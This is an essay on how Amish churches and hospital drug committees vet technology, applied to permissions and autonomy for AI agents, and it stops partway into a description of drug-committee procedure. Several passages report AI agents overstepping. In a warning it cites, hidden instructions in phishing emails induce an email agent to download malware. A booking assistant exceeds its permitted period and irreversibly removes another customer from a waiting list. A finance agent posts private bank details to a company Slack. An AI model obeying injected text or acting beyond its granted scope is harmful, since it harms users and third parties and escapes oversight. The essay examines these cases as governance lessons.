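# How communities vet new technologies, and what organizations can learn from them when giving AI agents more autonomy

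## What vetting means and what an AI agent is permitted to do

Vetting is a group's review of a technology before its members may use it. The group can be a church, a hospital, a school system or the volunteers who maintain a piece of software. Someone other than the person who wants to use the technology takes part in the decision, which binds all members.

The best-known example of a community that vets technology is the Amish, a Christian group in North America whose stricter members still travel by horse and buggy. Each Amish congregation, or church district, has its own mostly unwritten rules, the Ordnung, covering things such as cars, telephones and electricity from the public grid. In a hospital, the pharmacy and therapeutics committee, or drug committee, decides which drugs go on the formulary, the hospital's list of approved drugs, and sets any limits on each. School districts, the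 local bodies that run public schools in the United States, decide which software teachers and pupils may use for schoolwork. Wikipedia and some open-source projects vet software agents that would edit or contribute.

### Who else could decide

*Diffusion of Innovations* summarizes a standard theory of how new practices spread, which sorts decisions by who makes them. In an optional decision, each person chooses independently. In a collective decision, the members of a group reach consensus. In an authority decision, a few people with power or expertise choose for the rest. Vetting has elements of both collective and authority decisions. An Amish church's vetting is closer to a collective decision, while on a drug committee a few people decide for a whole hospital.

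Individuals choose most personal technology for themselves, and lately many AI agents have entered workplaces the same way. The technology adviser Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, describes employees who connect an assistant to their work email by clicking Allow on a consent screen. Most Microsoft 365 setups don't prevent this. The employee decides alone, even though the inbox also holds messages from colleagues and clients who had no say in the decision.

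A manager's purchase affects more people. The manager alone picks a product for the staff, usually because it does the job at an acceptable price, and the staff find out afterwards. The purchase starts to become vetting if the manager first asks the people it will affect and is willing to accept a refusal.

Government regulation covers everyone in a territory. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a drug. A hospital's drug committee then decides whether the hospital will stock an approved drug and for which patients. So a vetting group works within the law, but it can be stricter than the regulator and can take account of local facts that no national body would know.

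### The possible decisions

A group vetting a technology has more options than yes and no. Kevin Kelly, a former editor at *Wired* magazine, gives Amish examples of all the main options in *Amish Hackers*, an essay he published on his website, The Technium, in about 2009.

- Admission: members may use the technology freely. Kelly found Amish farmers enthusiastic about genetically modified corn, because fewer stalks break and somebody has to pitch the broken ones by hand.
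- Limited admission, also called restricted status: only certain users, purposes, places or amounts. Some churches allow tractors on the farm if they have steel wheels, which keep them off the road.
- Trial: use limited in time and scope, meant to produce evidence for a decision. By an anecdote Kelly repeats, two ministers who were also contractors asked to use cell phones, and the bishops had them leave the phones in their drivers' vans while the community watched.
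- Refusal: many Old Order churches said no to owning cars when cars were new, and have never changed their minds. Members do ride in other people's.
- Withdrawal: the group takes back an admission. A few Amish got credit cards, some farmers fell into debt that their families had to help repay, and the elders ruled the cards out.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Kelly calls the credit-card years a trial period, though he mentions no agreed length or test. In a trial like that, a technology easily becomes admitted without anyone deciding to admit it. The usual safeguard is re-review, in which a group decides again on something it has already admitted, either on a schedule or after something has changed.

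### What an AI agent is in late 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools such as email, files, code or payments. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for the government of New South Wales, distinguishes agents by these tools from basic chatbots, which only generate text. For example, an agent with the right tools can buy a plane ticket, while a basic chatbot can only recommend a flight.

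There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. A definition based on tools is the most practical for deciding what an agent may do, because an organization can list an agent's tools much more easily than it can measure how independent the agent is.

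Programmers took up agents first. Anthropic says users of its coding agent, Claude Code, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Personal agents followed, and Heaton says they went from a hobby to a product category in the past year. *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (The News International, 2026), an article about users who hand over email passwords and credit cards, names three of them, Instinct, Rene and Meta's Muse. In offices, the likely uses are routine. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists managing calendars and drafting policy documents among them. Even these tasks require delegated access, meaning that the agent acts for a particular person with some of that person's rights.

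A permission is a kind of action that an agent may take. Six kinds cover most of what organizations have to decide about.

| Permission | What the agent may do | An ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open mail, files, records or accounts | Summarize an inbox |
| Write | Create, change or delete records and files | Move an appointment |
| Send | Message people or post in a channel | Remind people of a meeting |
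| Spend | Pay, or commit someone to paying | Buy a train ticket |
| Run code | Execute programs, including ones it has just written | Fix a fault in a website |
| Delegate | Give work to other agents | Have a second agent check figures |

The rows of the table are not ranked by risk. Even reading carries risk, because an agent that reads email reads whatever strangers put there. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers can hide instructions in phishing emails to induce an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software. Permission to write can have effects that the person who granted it did not intend. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) recounts how an assistant, asked to reserve gym classes, booked beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The last two rows can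 include all the others, since a program can delete files or send messages, and a second agent may hold permissions that the first lacks.

### Permission and autonomy are separate

Autonomy is how much an agent does before a person checks it. People often confuse it with permission, and a small household accident that Heaton retells illustrates the difference.

Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up an agent to write him a monthly report on his personal bank accounts. He gave it read-only access to the accounts and told it to report only to him, in a group chat named "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, it posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses to a channel called "Exec-team" in his company's Slack. This happened without any attack, because Mac had once linked the company Slack to one agent and all his other agents could use that link too.

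The agent could read Mac's bank accounts and send messages to his colleagues, although Mac believed he had granted it only a narrow permission. The harm came from combining the two permissions, since neither alone would have disclosed anything. The agent had complete autonomy for this task because no person looked at the report before it went out.

An agent's permissions and its autonomy can be changed separately. If Mac had kept the Slack connection but approved every outgoing message, the agent would have had a wide permission and little autonomy, and he would probably have noticed the wrong channel. If he had cut the Slack connection and let the agent file its reports in a private folder with nobody watching, it would have had plenty of autonomy and a narrow permission. Its report could not then have reached the head of product, who ended up telling Mac about it. Mac instead disconnected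 everything, including his calendars and payments, which is the bluntest form of withdrawal.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes the same distinction more abstractly. It treats autonomy as something the developer designs, separately from how capable the agent is. An agent whose only tool is a calculator might run all day in the background without supervision, while an agent with many tools might stop to ask its user for feedback. Some companies already separate capability from autonomy in practice. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for oil-field engineers at ExxonMobil that could carry out multi-step tasks, but that the company allows only to give advice.

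Two forms of checking recur in hospitals and in software. Under approval before use, a reviewer must agree to each restricted action, or each use of a restricted item, before it happens. Under review after use, the action goes ahead and a reviewer examines it later and gives feedback. An organization that wants to give an agent more room can widen its permissions, loosen the checking, or do both, but it should decide on each separately. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners advise organizations to deploy agents incrementally and to limit them to low-risk tasks. Someone still has to decide which tasks are low-risk and when to expand the deployment.

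### Where the comparison with AI came from

Kelly's essay describes how the Amish choose which technologies to use. He wrote it to correct the picture of them as people who reject technology, and it does not mention AI. A keen early adopter, whom he calls Ivan, asks his bishop for permission to try a new device. The bishop agrees, on the condition that Ivan give it up if the church decides it is not helping him or is hurting others. Ivan's family, neighbors and bishop then watch what happens, and the bishops can still say no years later.

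He drew four lessons from the Amish. They are selective, and ban more technologies than they adopt. They judge a technology by experience instead of theory. They want it to strengthen family and community and to help them keep some distance from the outside world. They make these choices as a community.

Kelly writes that the Amish default is "no", but also that they let enthusiasts try things until harm appears, which sounds more like a provisional yes. Perhaps both are true, and the default is no for members in general but a supervised yes for Ivan. Kelly was unsure that the method would work outside these churches. He thought other people were good at trying things but bad at giving them up as a group, and he had seen no evidence of that changing.

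Ethan Zuckerman, who studies the internet at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, applied the idea to AI in *The Amish approach to AI* (Prospect, October 2024). He had tested NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions from documents the user supplies, on a long article from his own lab about the size of YouTube. It produced a good abstract and footnoted answers, and when he asked whether snakes are amphibians, it replied that its documents were about social media. This unsettled him more than a worse tool would have. He had been able to warn students off chatbots because they made things up, but he might come to rely on this one for work he enjoyed and was supposed to teach. He considered the example of the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines that threatened their trades, but preferred that of the Amish as Kelly had described them. The essay ends by asking whether scholars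 and writers can have "an Amish-inspired conversation" about what they want from these systems and whether the changes are worth the drawbacks.

He asked only for a conversation. He did not name a body to hold it, a test for tools to pass, or anyone with the power to refuse them. His next essay on the theme was broader. UMass Amherst (2025) summarizes it as a call for a global conversation about AI and sustainability.

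*Why We Need Amistics for AI*, published in The New Atlantis, takes the word "Amistics" from Neal Stephenson's 2015 novel *Seveneves*, where it means the choices a culture makes about which technologies to adopt. On this view, every culture makes such choices, and the Amish are unusual in knowing that they do.

These writers asked whether a community should adopt a kind of tool, not whether an agent should be able to send email. Organizations granting permissions face narrower questions like the second one, and face them much more often. The Amish example may still help answer them, but the essays give no evidence that it does.

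### What each kind of evidence can show

Kelly visited the Amish several times, and Zuckerman relied on Kelly. Fieldworkers stay longer, watch what people do, and ask again. Lindsay Ems spent three years studying Amish communities and interviewed about 30 of their leading figures. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, she reports repeatedly meeting people who owned a cell phone despite their church's rule against it. She concluded that they were adapting the rule in conversation with family and church, not exploiting loopholes. Even if the rules had been written down, reading them would not have revealed this. But fieldwork covers few places and depends on who is willing to talk, and leaders may view the system more favorably than a member who has got into trouble under it. Fieldworkers also can't observe how the same community would have behaved under different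 rules.

Rulebooks, such as a hospital's written policies, establish who may decide, on what grounds, and what limits they can impose. They don't show whether anyone follows the rules.

Surveys can measure how common a practice is across hundreds of institutions. But the people who fill them in are often describing their own departments, and the institutions that don't reply may be worse run. If hospitals with strict committees have fewer drug errors, the strictness may be the cause, or better funding may explain both.

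Separating those explanations requires a controlled study. For example, researchers might require approval before drugs are used on some wards and review after use on others. If they assign enough wards at random, a later difference between the two groups is probably due to the rule. The result holds only for the drugs, wards and outcomes studied. Applying it to AI agents requires a further argument from outside the study.

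Case reports, like the one about Mac's misdirected bank report, show that something can happen and often how. They can't be used to estimate how frequently it happens, because people don't write articles about agents that post to the right channel.

Usage data are the records that software keeps of what people and agents did. They do not depend on anyone's memory, and they can be very large. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent. The researchers acknowledged that the data came from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and that the company's own model classified them. They saw each action in this sample in isolation, so they could not tell whether a financial trade had really gone through or whether a person had later reviewed the agent's work. Records of human approval are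 also limited, because a click on "approve" looks the same whether or not the person read what they were approving.

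## Fieldwork on how Amish churches decide

In Kelly's essay, an early adopter asks his bishop for permission to try a device, and the bishop agrees, with conditions. Researchers who have spent longer with the Amish describe a vaguer process, in which it is often unclear whether or when anyone gave permission.

The Amish do not all decide alike. Erik German writes in the New York Magazine story *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026) that the United States has about 2,600 Amish churches. No national body can overrule them. Neighboring churches stay roughly aligned because they want to remain on good terms.

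### The procedure in a church district

The historian Steven Nolt gives the clearest short account in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, a 2015 article about cell phones. A church district has roughly 16 to 20 households. Its leaders are usually a bishop, two ministers and a deacon, all of them men. The Amish do not baptize children, so young people join the church by asking for baptism, mostly between 17 and 21. Every baptized man and woman has an equal vote.

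Twice a year, before communion, the members go over the Ordnung together, nearly always from memory. Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*, a guide that draws on the work of the sociologist Donald Kraybill, puts the meeting two weeks before the service. The leaders ask members whether they agree with the rules, and the congregation does not take communion until it has dealt with any disputes. The church therefore reviews its rules on a fixed schedule, and members have an unusual incentive to resolve disagreements, because a quarrel over one rule delays a communion that every member wants.

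The burden of proof falls on whoever wants a change. But according to Nolt, the meeting mostly reaffirms old customs, which leaves members plenty of leeway where no custom exists. For example, a district might repeat its ban on telephones in the house without saying whether a shared phone has to stand at the end of the lane or can go in a shop right beside the house. Members can stretch a rule like this for months or years, and the district may eventually accept what they are doing or call on them to pull back.

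Jameson Wetmore, who studies technology and society at Arizona State University, gave Quartz a simpler example. A man gets fed up with axes and starts using a chainsaw. No rule forbids it, though he may get stern looks from his neighbors. At the next twice-yearly meeting, the members discuss whether they want chainsaws and talk a little about the man who already has one.

In these accounts, the Amish default depends on whether an existing rule covers the new technology, whereas Kelly thought the default was "no". If no rule covers it, the first user starts using it and the church reviews it later. An employee who connects an AI assistant to a work email account is in much the same position, except that colleagues are less likely to notice the assistant than neighbors are to hear a chainsaw.

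The bishop's power lies mainly in setting the agenda. He cannot decide for the church, but he can put off a vote on something new or ignore it while members quietly adopt it. According to Amish America, leaders sometimes allow a technology for a while before bringing it up, or wait to see how it works out in another district. If enough members feel strongly, a bishop who won't discuss the matter faces considerable pressure.

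Amish churches also learn from their non-Amish neighbors. "The Amish use us as an experiment," Wetmore told Quartz. When he asked one man why he didn't drive, the man asked whether Wetmore knew his neighbors' names, and Wetmore admitted he did not. A church can get this kind of evidence without trying a technology itself, but only after other people have lived with it for years.

### What members look for

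Nolt found that the Amish care less about efficiency than about how a technology affects relationships, and above all whether it lets people manage without one another. For example, they ban grid electricity but don't object to electricity itself. They worry that a house with an outlet in every room is ready for any appliance, so the family has in effect already accepted whatever appliance comes next. They prefer to decide on each device first and then find a way to power it, such as batteries for a clock or propane for a refrigerator.

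An inverter, which turns battery current into the kind that household appliances use, raises the same worry. Its current could also run a television or a computer, according to a summary of Wetmore's research published on the website Peaceful Societies. Letting an AI agent run code raises a similar problem, because the organization that grants that permission has not decided what the agent will do with it.

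### The popular version of the procedure

A simpler account of how the Amish decide circulates in the press. *What we can learn from the Amish about life without a mobile*, a journalist's 2025 report in the Star on a trip to Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, cites Nolt as saying that any member can propose a new technology, the community votes after a practical trial, and the district's bishop has a veto. The report paraphrases this part of the interview instead of quoting it, so either Nolt or the journalist may have simplified the process.

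The fieldwork most strongly supports the claim that members have a formal vote, although the churches aim for unity and would not be content with a bare majority.

The fieldwork partly supports the proposal. Ordinary members do start the process, but often by using a technology instead of asking about it. In other accounts, the leaders act first. White (2023) reports in *Lindsay Ems, Virtually Amish*, a review of Ems's book on the Indiana Amish, that senior church officials debate the pros and cons of a technology before they put it to the members. Elizabethtown College, which is in Lancaster County and has a center for Amish studies, likewise says in *Regulations* that church leaders update the rules, usually with input from members. There are some 2,600 churches, so both patterns probably exist.

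In the accounts of Nolt, Wetmore and Ems, members then use the technology while others watch, but nobody sets an end date or says beforehand what would count as failure. "Trial" is therefore a loose term for this stage. *Amish Workarounds* (Ems, 2014) calls it a period of improvisation. The two ministers in Kelly's anecdote, who had to leave their phones in their drivers' vans, were closer to a real trial than most Amish innovators are.

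The claim that bishops hold a veto has the weakest support. Bishops can lose disputes over technology, though a bishop can also delay a decision so long that the delay amounts to a refusal, which a visitor might reasonably call a veto. In the 1980s, for example, members of a northern Indiana settlement wanted kerosene refrigerators, and some church leaders disagreed. According to Ems's summary of the anthropologist Dachang Cong's findings, many of the churches adopted the refrigerators, one conservative bishop lost his position, and a small group left to form a stricter community in southern Michigan.

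An organization could not cite Amish experience as evidence for a fixed trial period or an executive veto in its policy for AI agents. It could easily base such a policy on the popular account of how Amish churches decide, and the policy might still be a good one.

### Use without ownership, and limits by place

Few technologies are completely off limits to the Amish. Television is one, and air travel is another for almost all groups. Churches more often restrict a technology than ban it, and they use two main kinds of restriction.

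Amish churches distinguish between using a technology and owning it. A man may hire a non-Amish driver but not buy a car, and a shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights but not install them at home. Nolt sees a consistent purpose in this distinction, because people who don't own a thing have to depend on someone who does, though outsiders often take it for hypocrisy. The same reasoning applies to companies. If non-Amish partners hold 51 percent of a business, it may operate well outside the Ordnung, because the Amish partner has given up control.

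Business owners have applied the principle to computers. The men Ems interviewed in northern Indiana relied on non-Amish people, and sometimes on young people, to do their banking online, file their taxes and build their websites. One of them, whom she calls Amos, compared the arrangement to his Amish clothes, which make it harder for him to go places he shouldn't. Having to ask someone else slows him down and means another person knows what he is doing. An organization could get a similar effect by letting an agent prepare payments that only a named employee can send.

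The other line depends on where a technology is used. The rules are strictest in schools, most of which have only a clock, a stove and a hand pump for water. Homes come next, because children grow up in them and the Amish use them for church services, weddings and funerals. The rules are looser in barns and shops, and looser still on distant building sites. Nolt gives the example of a church that forbids power tools in a woodworker's shop at home but lets a contractor use a wider range of equipment when he builds houses for outsiders.

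What a tool would replace in a given place also seems to matter, since distance does not explain every limit. Elizabethtown College mentions farmers who keep a tractor at the barn but may not take it into the field.

### The informal side of the rules

Lindsay Ems's three years of fieldwork cover what happens between the twice-yearly meetings more fully than Nolt's article does. Ems identified three informal mechanisms that work alongside the Ordnung.

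The first is teaching people how to use a technology properly. Bishops, ministers and deacons do most of this teaching, in public and private conversations where they also learn how members feel and try to sway them. A businessman she calls Sam stressed that young people need to hear "the why" behind a rule as well as the rule.

Amish communities also use existing arrangements to decide how to handle new technologies. *Virtually Amish* (Ems, 2021), a conference paper, points out that a business that already pays outsiders for driving, accounting and printing can treat the internet as one more job to hand over. Leon, a bishop who makes furniture, similarly judged new technologies by whether they fit the category of a "tool for work." His church had recently begun to allow photo identification, despite its objection to pictures of people, because he could no longer travel to Canada on business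 without a passport. He was willing to see a plain cell phone as a tool for work too, but a smartphone with a camera and internet access seemed to him more of a toy.

The remaining mechanism is identity. Members treat the proper use of a technology as a sign of who they are. This may help explain why the kerosene refrigerators won acceptance. Cong argued that they did not change the visible marks of Amish life, such as buggies and plain clothes, and that only visitors to the kitchen saw them.

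Ems also met a minister who seemed to rely on these mechanisms almost entirely. Noah, 57, used a smartphone, email and text messages, and had a Facebook account. He thought how people used a technology mattered more than whether they used it, and he talked about setting an example, asking others to hold him accountable and admitting mistakes.

Her evidence is skewed toward church leaders. All five men in the 2014 article were ministers, deacons or bishops who owned businesses, and one of them introduced her to the other four. The book drew on more people (35, according to Nolt's 2023 review, *Virtually Amish*), but they were also businesspeople, and many were church leaders. Leaders are likely to think that their teaching works, so she might have heard something different from a teenager.

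### Telephones

In the early 1900s, Amish families in Lancaster County installed telephones at home. Gossip over the lines led to a series of conflicts, and in 1910 the households disconnected their service together. Nolt takes this history from Diane Zimmerman Umble's study of the telephone in Amish and Mennonite life. The church concluded that a telephone removes the gestures, dress and silences that give a conversation its meaning.

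This withdrawal did not last in its original form. Phones were useful in some cases, so families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. Businesspeople later moved their phones closer to their shops. Some still advertise a "best time to call" of 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning, when the owner stands beside an outdoor phone. Umble found that over the twentieth century the Lancaster Amish came to see the telephone less as a threat and more as something they needed for business, reaching doctors and keeping up with family.

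Cell phones arrived in the early 1990s with building contractors, who worked on new houses that had no landlines yet. One Amish man told Nolt that landlines had been all right in certain circumstances, "and so cell phones kind of became 'okay 2.0.'" Much of the Amish world might have gradually accepted cell phones, but then the phones gained texting and cameras and, after 2007, fast internet access, which most churches already opposed.

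The churches now had to reconsider a device that many members already carried. Supporters argued that cell phones, like the older phones, were business tools that people used away from home and that several workers could share. Critics, including some business owners, replied that these similarities were superficial. School districts face the same difficulty when software they have approved gains AI features, and so does any organization whose AI agent gets a new tool in an update.

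In 2014 Ems wrote that the usual procedure of limiting the physical device may work well for technologies with few functions, but that churches might need more teaching and example as devices took on more varied tasks. On one visit she had seen how a limit based on place could fail for phones. A couple kept a charger attached to a car battery on their bedroom floor, about five feet from their baby's crib.

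In 2014, a businessman who had given up his own cell phone told young people in Lancaster that individuals cannot make consistently good choices alone, which is why the church makes choices together. In Nolt's reading, an internet phone undermines this process because it makes choices private and invisible to the rest of the church.

Amish churches have responded very differently to phones. By 2015, cell phones had been fairly common around Shipshewana, Indiana, for at least ten years. The Swartzentruber Amish of upstate New York, who are among the strictest groups, won't speak into any phone and ask non-Amish neighbors to make calls for them.

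In some districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania, members replaced their cell phones with a box that carries calls over the air to an ordinary cordless phone. The box can run on a battery and be taken to a job site, but it can't send texts or show video, and it is too big to hide easily. Nolt thinks it significant that this let the churches decide about telephones separately from the internet.

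The black-box phone, which Ems came across during her fieldwork, follows the same idea. About 100 construction crews left one settlement every day and needed to make calls. Several ministers wanted members to give up their cell phones because they feared that private texting would help people carry on affairs and that smartphones would tempt them to look at pornography. The black-box phone is a landline phone with an attachment that connects it to the cellular network. It draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter, and one builder puts his version in a plywood box. The crew shares the phone, and everyone nearby can hear the call.

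The ministers hoped the device would make personal cell phones unnecessary, but that hope is not evidence that it did. These churches asked which functions the crews needed and accepted a device with only those functions. If they had considered only whether to allow or ban cell phones, they would have had to choose between the crews' livelihoods and the ministers' fears. An organization can limit an AI agent in the same way, and more easily than the Amish could limit a phone, because it can often switch off individual tools without building anything.

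### The plain computer

Allen Hoover belongs to the Old Order Mennonites, a group related to the Amish. Since 2004 he has sold a computer for people like himself. It has a word processor, spreadsheets, drawing programs and accounting software, but no internet connection, music or games. In *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish*, a January 2026 interview in The Inquirer, he explained that every machine is alike. With ordinary computers, he said, 50 homes would have 50 different systems, and his children would find uses for one that he had no idea about.

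Some Amish business owners wanted software. A deli owner in Lancaster County told Michigan Public (2013) that he kept his accounts with paper and pencil and would love to have QuickBooks, a common accounting program. Going without software could be expensive. Amos and his co-owners in Indiana lost $200,000 by underpricing goods in their large shop before they installed a computerized inventory system with the internet disabled. They were not sure the choice was right religiously, but by Ems's account they made it among themselves.

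Similarly, Hoover met with businesspeople to find out what they needed but never asked the church for permission, which he now thinks was probably a mistake. Some communities banned the machine because it was too close to an ordinary computer. More often, communities adopted it and then grew dissatisfied because he wouldn't add programs. They built their own versions and "eventually drifted into the internet world", he told The Inquirer.

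This is one seller's recollection, and he markets his computers partly on his refusal to add features. But it suggests that the plain computer is a less stable solution than Ems's essay makes it seem. A restricted version of a technology can satisfy people permanently, or it can get them used to the technology and leave them wanting the features it lacks. Neither Hoover nor the churches could prevent the second outcome once other people could build the machines.

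### AI in Holmes County

Holmes County, Ohio, has the highest concentration of Amish of any American county, according to *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI*. German's 2026 reporting there centers on the Wengerds, an extended family of business owners. Daniel Wengerd, a minister, took part in his congregation's decisions to bar smartphones and social media but allow e-bikes, flip phones, solar power and filtered internet access. He also used a chatbot to help write a Valentine's note to his wife, who noticed that it didn't sound like him.

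Members of the family and other local businessmen mostly use AI to write emails, draft contracts and make spreadsheets, according to *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, Harrison Dupré's article about German's story. Ian Wengerd, who runs a metal-fabrication company with about 30 workers, started using AI soon after ChatGPT came out, "more or less testing it". None of the people German spoke to has a smartphone, and they go online almost only at work. John Wengerd, who is 19, said he can't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions, because when he gets home he is riding a horse or feeding chickens. The limit on where he can use the technology seems to be working, at least for him.

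His brother Lewis, 21, works for a concrete contractor who asked him to research an excavating machine. Lewis had no computer at hand and his church bans smartphones, so he called 1-800-CHATGPT, a number where an AI voice answers questions, on his flip phone. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* calls this an Amish workaround.

He may not have broken any rule. His church had decided about one device, and he got the service through another that it allowed. Shane Mac's agent similarly got into his company's Slack over a link he had set up for a different agent. Anyone who wants to control a service has to consider every route to it, and a rule about phones does not cover them all.

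Very few Amish people use AI. Marcus Yoder of the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have web access, and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of around 40,000 people, that would be fewer than 2,000, or under 5 percent. His estimate is an informed guess, and Amish America raises the possibility that it doesn't account for young people, some of whom have easier access to phones.

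The reports from Holmes County describe AI use at the improvising stage, when a few members use a technology and their churches have not yet said much about it. They don't show that Amish churches have vetted and approved AI. The Wengerds use chatbots to answer questions and draft text, and none of them describes letting an agent send messages or spend money on its own.

### Shunning and unequal power

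Critics can argue that members follow the rules because the penalties for breaking them are so severe. If a member acquires a forbidden technology, the ministers visit and ask the person to "put it away". A member who keeps refusing may be excommunicated and shunned. Wetmore told Quartz that parents and siblings in the church can never speak to a shunned person again. An Amish man who has been shunned twice gave Amish America a milder account, saying that churches do it reluctantly, as a last resort, and that the relationship is restored when the person repents. An excommunicated member can usually return about six weeks after confessing.

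Defenders add that members accept the rules as adults, promising at baptism to obey the Ordnung and knowing the penalties. That is a fair reply to the charge that the rules are simply imposed, but a 19-year-old whose whole family belongs to the church can't refuse as freely as an employee can turn down a contract. Ems herself writes that shunning can be devastating, that the Amish strictly enforce gender roles and that children get little formal education. She doesn't think outsiders could adopt the Amish model wholesale.

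Employers have no penalty like this and should not want one, so they can't assume their staff would respect a vetting decision as most Amish members do.

Women's unequal position complicates the picture of a community deciding together, since only men can be leaders and the leaders control the agenda. Nolt replies that women have equal votes and that their opinions have sometimes been decisive, though he calls the evidence for this anecdotal. According to Rosenberg and Petre (2024), in *Symposium Review*, Rivka Neriya-Ben Shahar's book *Strictly Observant* shows that Amish women play a pivotal role in protecting their communities from outside media. But women could play that role without helping to make the rules. Ems's study can't settle how much say they have because, as White notes, she had access mainly to respected men and established church members, and heard little from women or the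 young.

### Members who break the rules

Ems kept coming across forbidden cell phones, and she took them as a sign that members were adapting the rules. In *Tech-savvy Amish*, a review of her book in Anabaptist World, David Weaver-Zercher, a historian of American religion, describes what he calls "The Unspoken Deal", in which ministers preach against phones and the internet but do little to stop business owners from using them unless something forces them to act. The owners keep their use discreet.

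He is not convinced that this shows respect for Amish values. He writes that it is a little like hearing that his son respects his values because he breaks the rules only when his father isn't looking. Neighbors soon find out about a car, but a bishop can't easily tell whether a member has got rid of a smartphone or put it in a drawer. The psychologist Charles Jantzi suggested in 2017 that, for this sort of reason, social media might prove a "fatal error" for the Amish. Weaver-Zercher expects them to come to terms with phones eventually, as they have with other things.

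The deal probably keeps the peace. But members may twice a year reaffirm a rule that no longer describes what they do, and the church loses the chance to learn from what the phone owners have found out.

### Splits

In the early 1960s, the ministers of the Lancaster settlement forbade certain modern machinery that many districts had already adopted. The ban was hard to enforce. In 1964 the bishops barred four districts from communion for not applying it, and in 1966 about 100 families left and became part of what people now call the New Order Amish. Banning the machinery after a long period of tolerated use did far more damage than refusing it at the start would have done.

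A former member of the breakaway group disputes that machinery was the main issue. In Amish America's *The New Order Amish in Lancaster County*, she recalls that the group wanted to study the Bible together and keep its young people away from alcohol and tobacco. When it wrote its own rules, it allowed more conveniences, including electricity and telephones at home. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a fight over technology can stand in for several other disagreements.

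Hoover expects another break. He told The Inquirer that the Lancaster Amish had found loopholes for smartphones and that the leaders were working through the problem. He said he was "pretty sure there is going to be a big split".

Scholars don't always count a split as a failure. Cong argued that accepting the refrigerators kept most of the Indiana settlement together, although a small minority left. Some families in the same region have moved to smaller, more remote communities because they wanted to live more strictly. Small independent churches can let people sort themselves this way, but a hospital or company whose staff disagree about an AI agent has to remain one institution.

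### Whether vetting keeps the Amish together

Wetmore told Quartz that about 75 percent of Amish children chose to join the church in the 1960s and 1970s, and that the latest figure was 95 percent. These figures don't show that vetting technology keeps people in the church, because all Amish churches do it and there is no Amish group without vetting to compare them with. The Amish also share a language, a faith, large networks of relatives and the threat of shunning, any of which could hold a community together.

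Comparisons between Amish groups don't settle whether restricting technology helps churches keep their children, either. New Order churches often allow more technology than the Old Order, and by the figures usually given they keep 50 to 65 percent of their children, against 80 to 95 percent for the Old Order. But the New Order Tobe, a small group that is liberal about technology, keeps about 80 percent. New Order churches also differ from the Old Order in how they treat courtship and, in some cases, in how strictly they shun, and these differences could affect how many children stay.

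Scholars of the Amish have mostly tried to explain how selective adoption could help rather than measure whether it does. Kraybill argues that the Amish survived by bargaining with modern life, and that if they had only resisted it they would now be "social antiques". Wueschner describes a shopkeeper in an Iowa community who installed an electronic cash register and a refrigerator run by a gasoline engine so that he could earn his living near home. Ems uses the case to show that a new technology can serve an old way of life. Nolt suggested in his 2023 review that the communities Ems studied be followed over time, which would at least show whether their limits on the internet last.

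New milk safety rules in the 1960s and 1970s created one chance for a better test. They required dairy farmers to chill their milk, stir it constantly and have it collected every day. Wetmore told Quartz that some Amish communities stopped selling milk and made cheese instead. Others installed propane-powered coolers and persuaded the wholesalers not to collect on Sundays. A researcher could compare how the farms and churches in the two groups fared afterwards. But the communities chose for themselves, so those that bought coolers may already have differed from those that turned to cheese.

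## Rulebooks and surveys of hospital drug committees

Hospital drug committees write down nearly all their rules, including who may request a drug, who votes on it and what a doctor may do with it afterwards. This gives other organizations much more to copy than they could get from the Amish, who review their rules from memory and leave much unsaid. Surveys and audits give some evidence of whether hospitals follow their own rules.

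Lists of approved drugs, called formularies, go back to the American military in the Revolutionary War, and hospitals adopted them more widely in the 1950s. In 1965 Medicare, the federal health insurance program, made a formulary a condition of payment, and the main hospital accreditor began to require an active drug committee. These requirements give nearly every American hospital strong reasons to keep a committee whether or not it improves care, so the number of committees is not evidence that they work.

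This history comes from *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Leber and colleagues, 2021), the standard that the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP) sets for its members. The charter of the drug committee at UCSF Health, the hospital system of the University of California, San Francisco, shows how one institution applies similar rules.

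### Who sits on the committee

The UCSF committee has 15 voting members. The Executive Medical Board appoints them to two-year terms and receives the committee's recommendations. The committee's members are doctors, pharmacists, nurses and other health professionals. Ciccarello and colleagues recommend also giving administrators a vote and including advisers who represent patients and families. They recommend term limits and a way to appeal decisions.

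Drug committees are usually committees of the medical staff, so the decisions that bind doctors come largely from their own colleagues. The UCSF committee meets once a month for 85 minutes, so it puts routine changes on a consent agenda, which members approve without discussion, and saves the time for contested items.

### From request to vote

Any clinician at UCSF may ask the committee to add a drug to the formulary, the hospital's list of approved drugs, but drug company representatives may not. At least two weeks before the meeting, the clinician must submit a form, a summary of the case for the drug and the name of someone to present it. The chair and secretary can decline to take up the request, for example because there is too little evidence. An Amish bishop has similar control over the agenda, but the committee's charter states this power openly, and committee staff must tell the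 clinician what has happened to the request.

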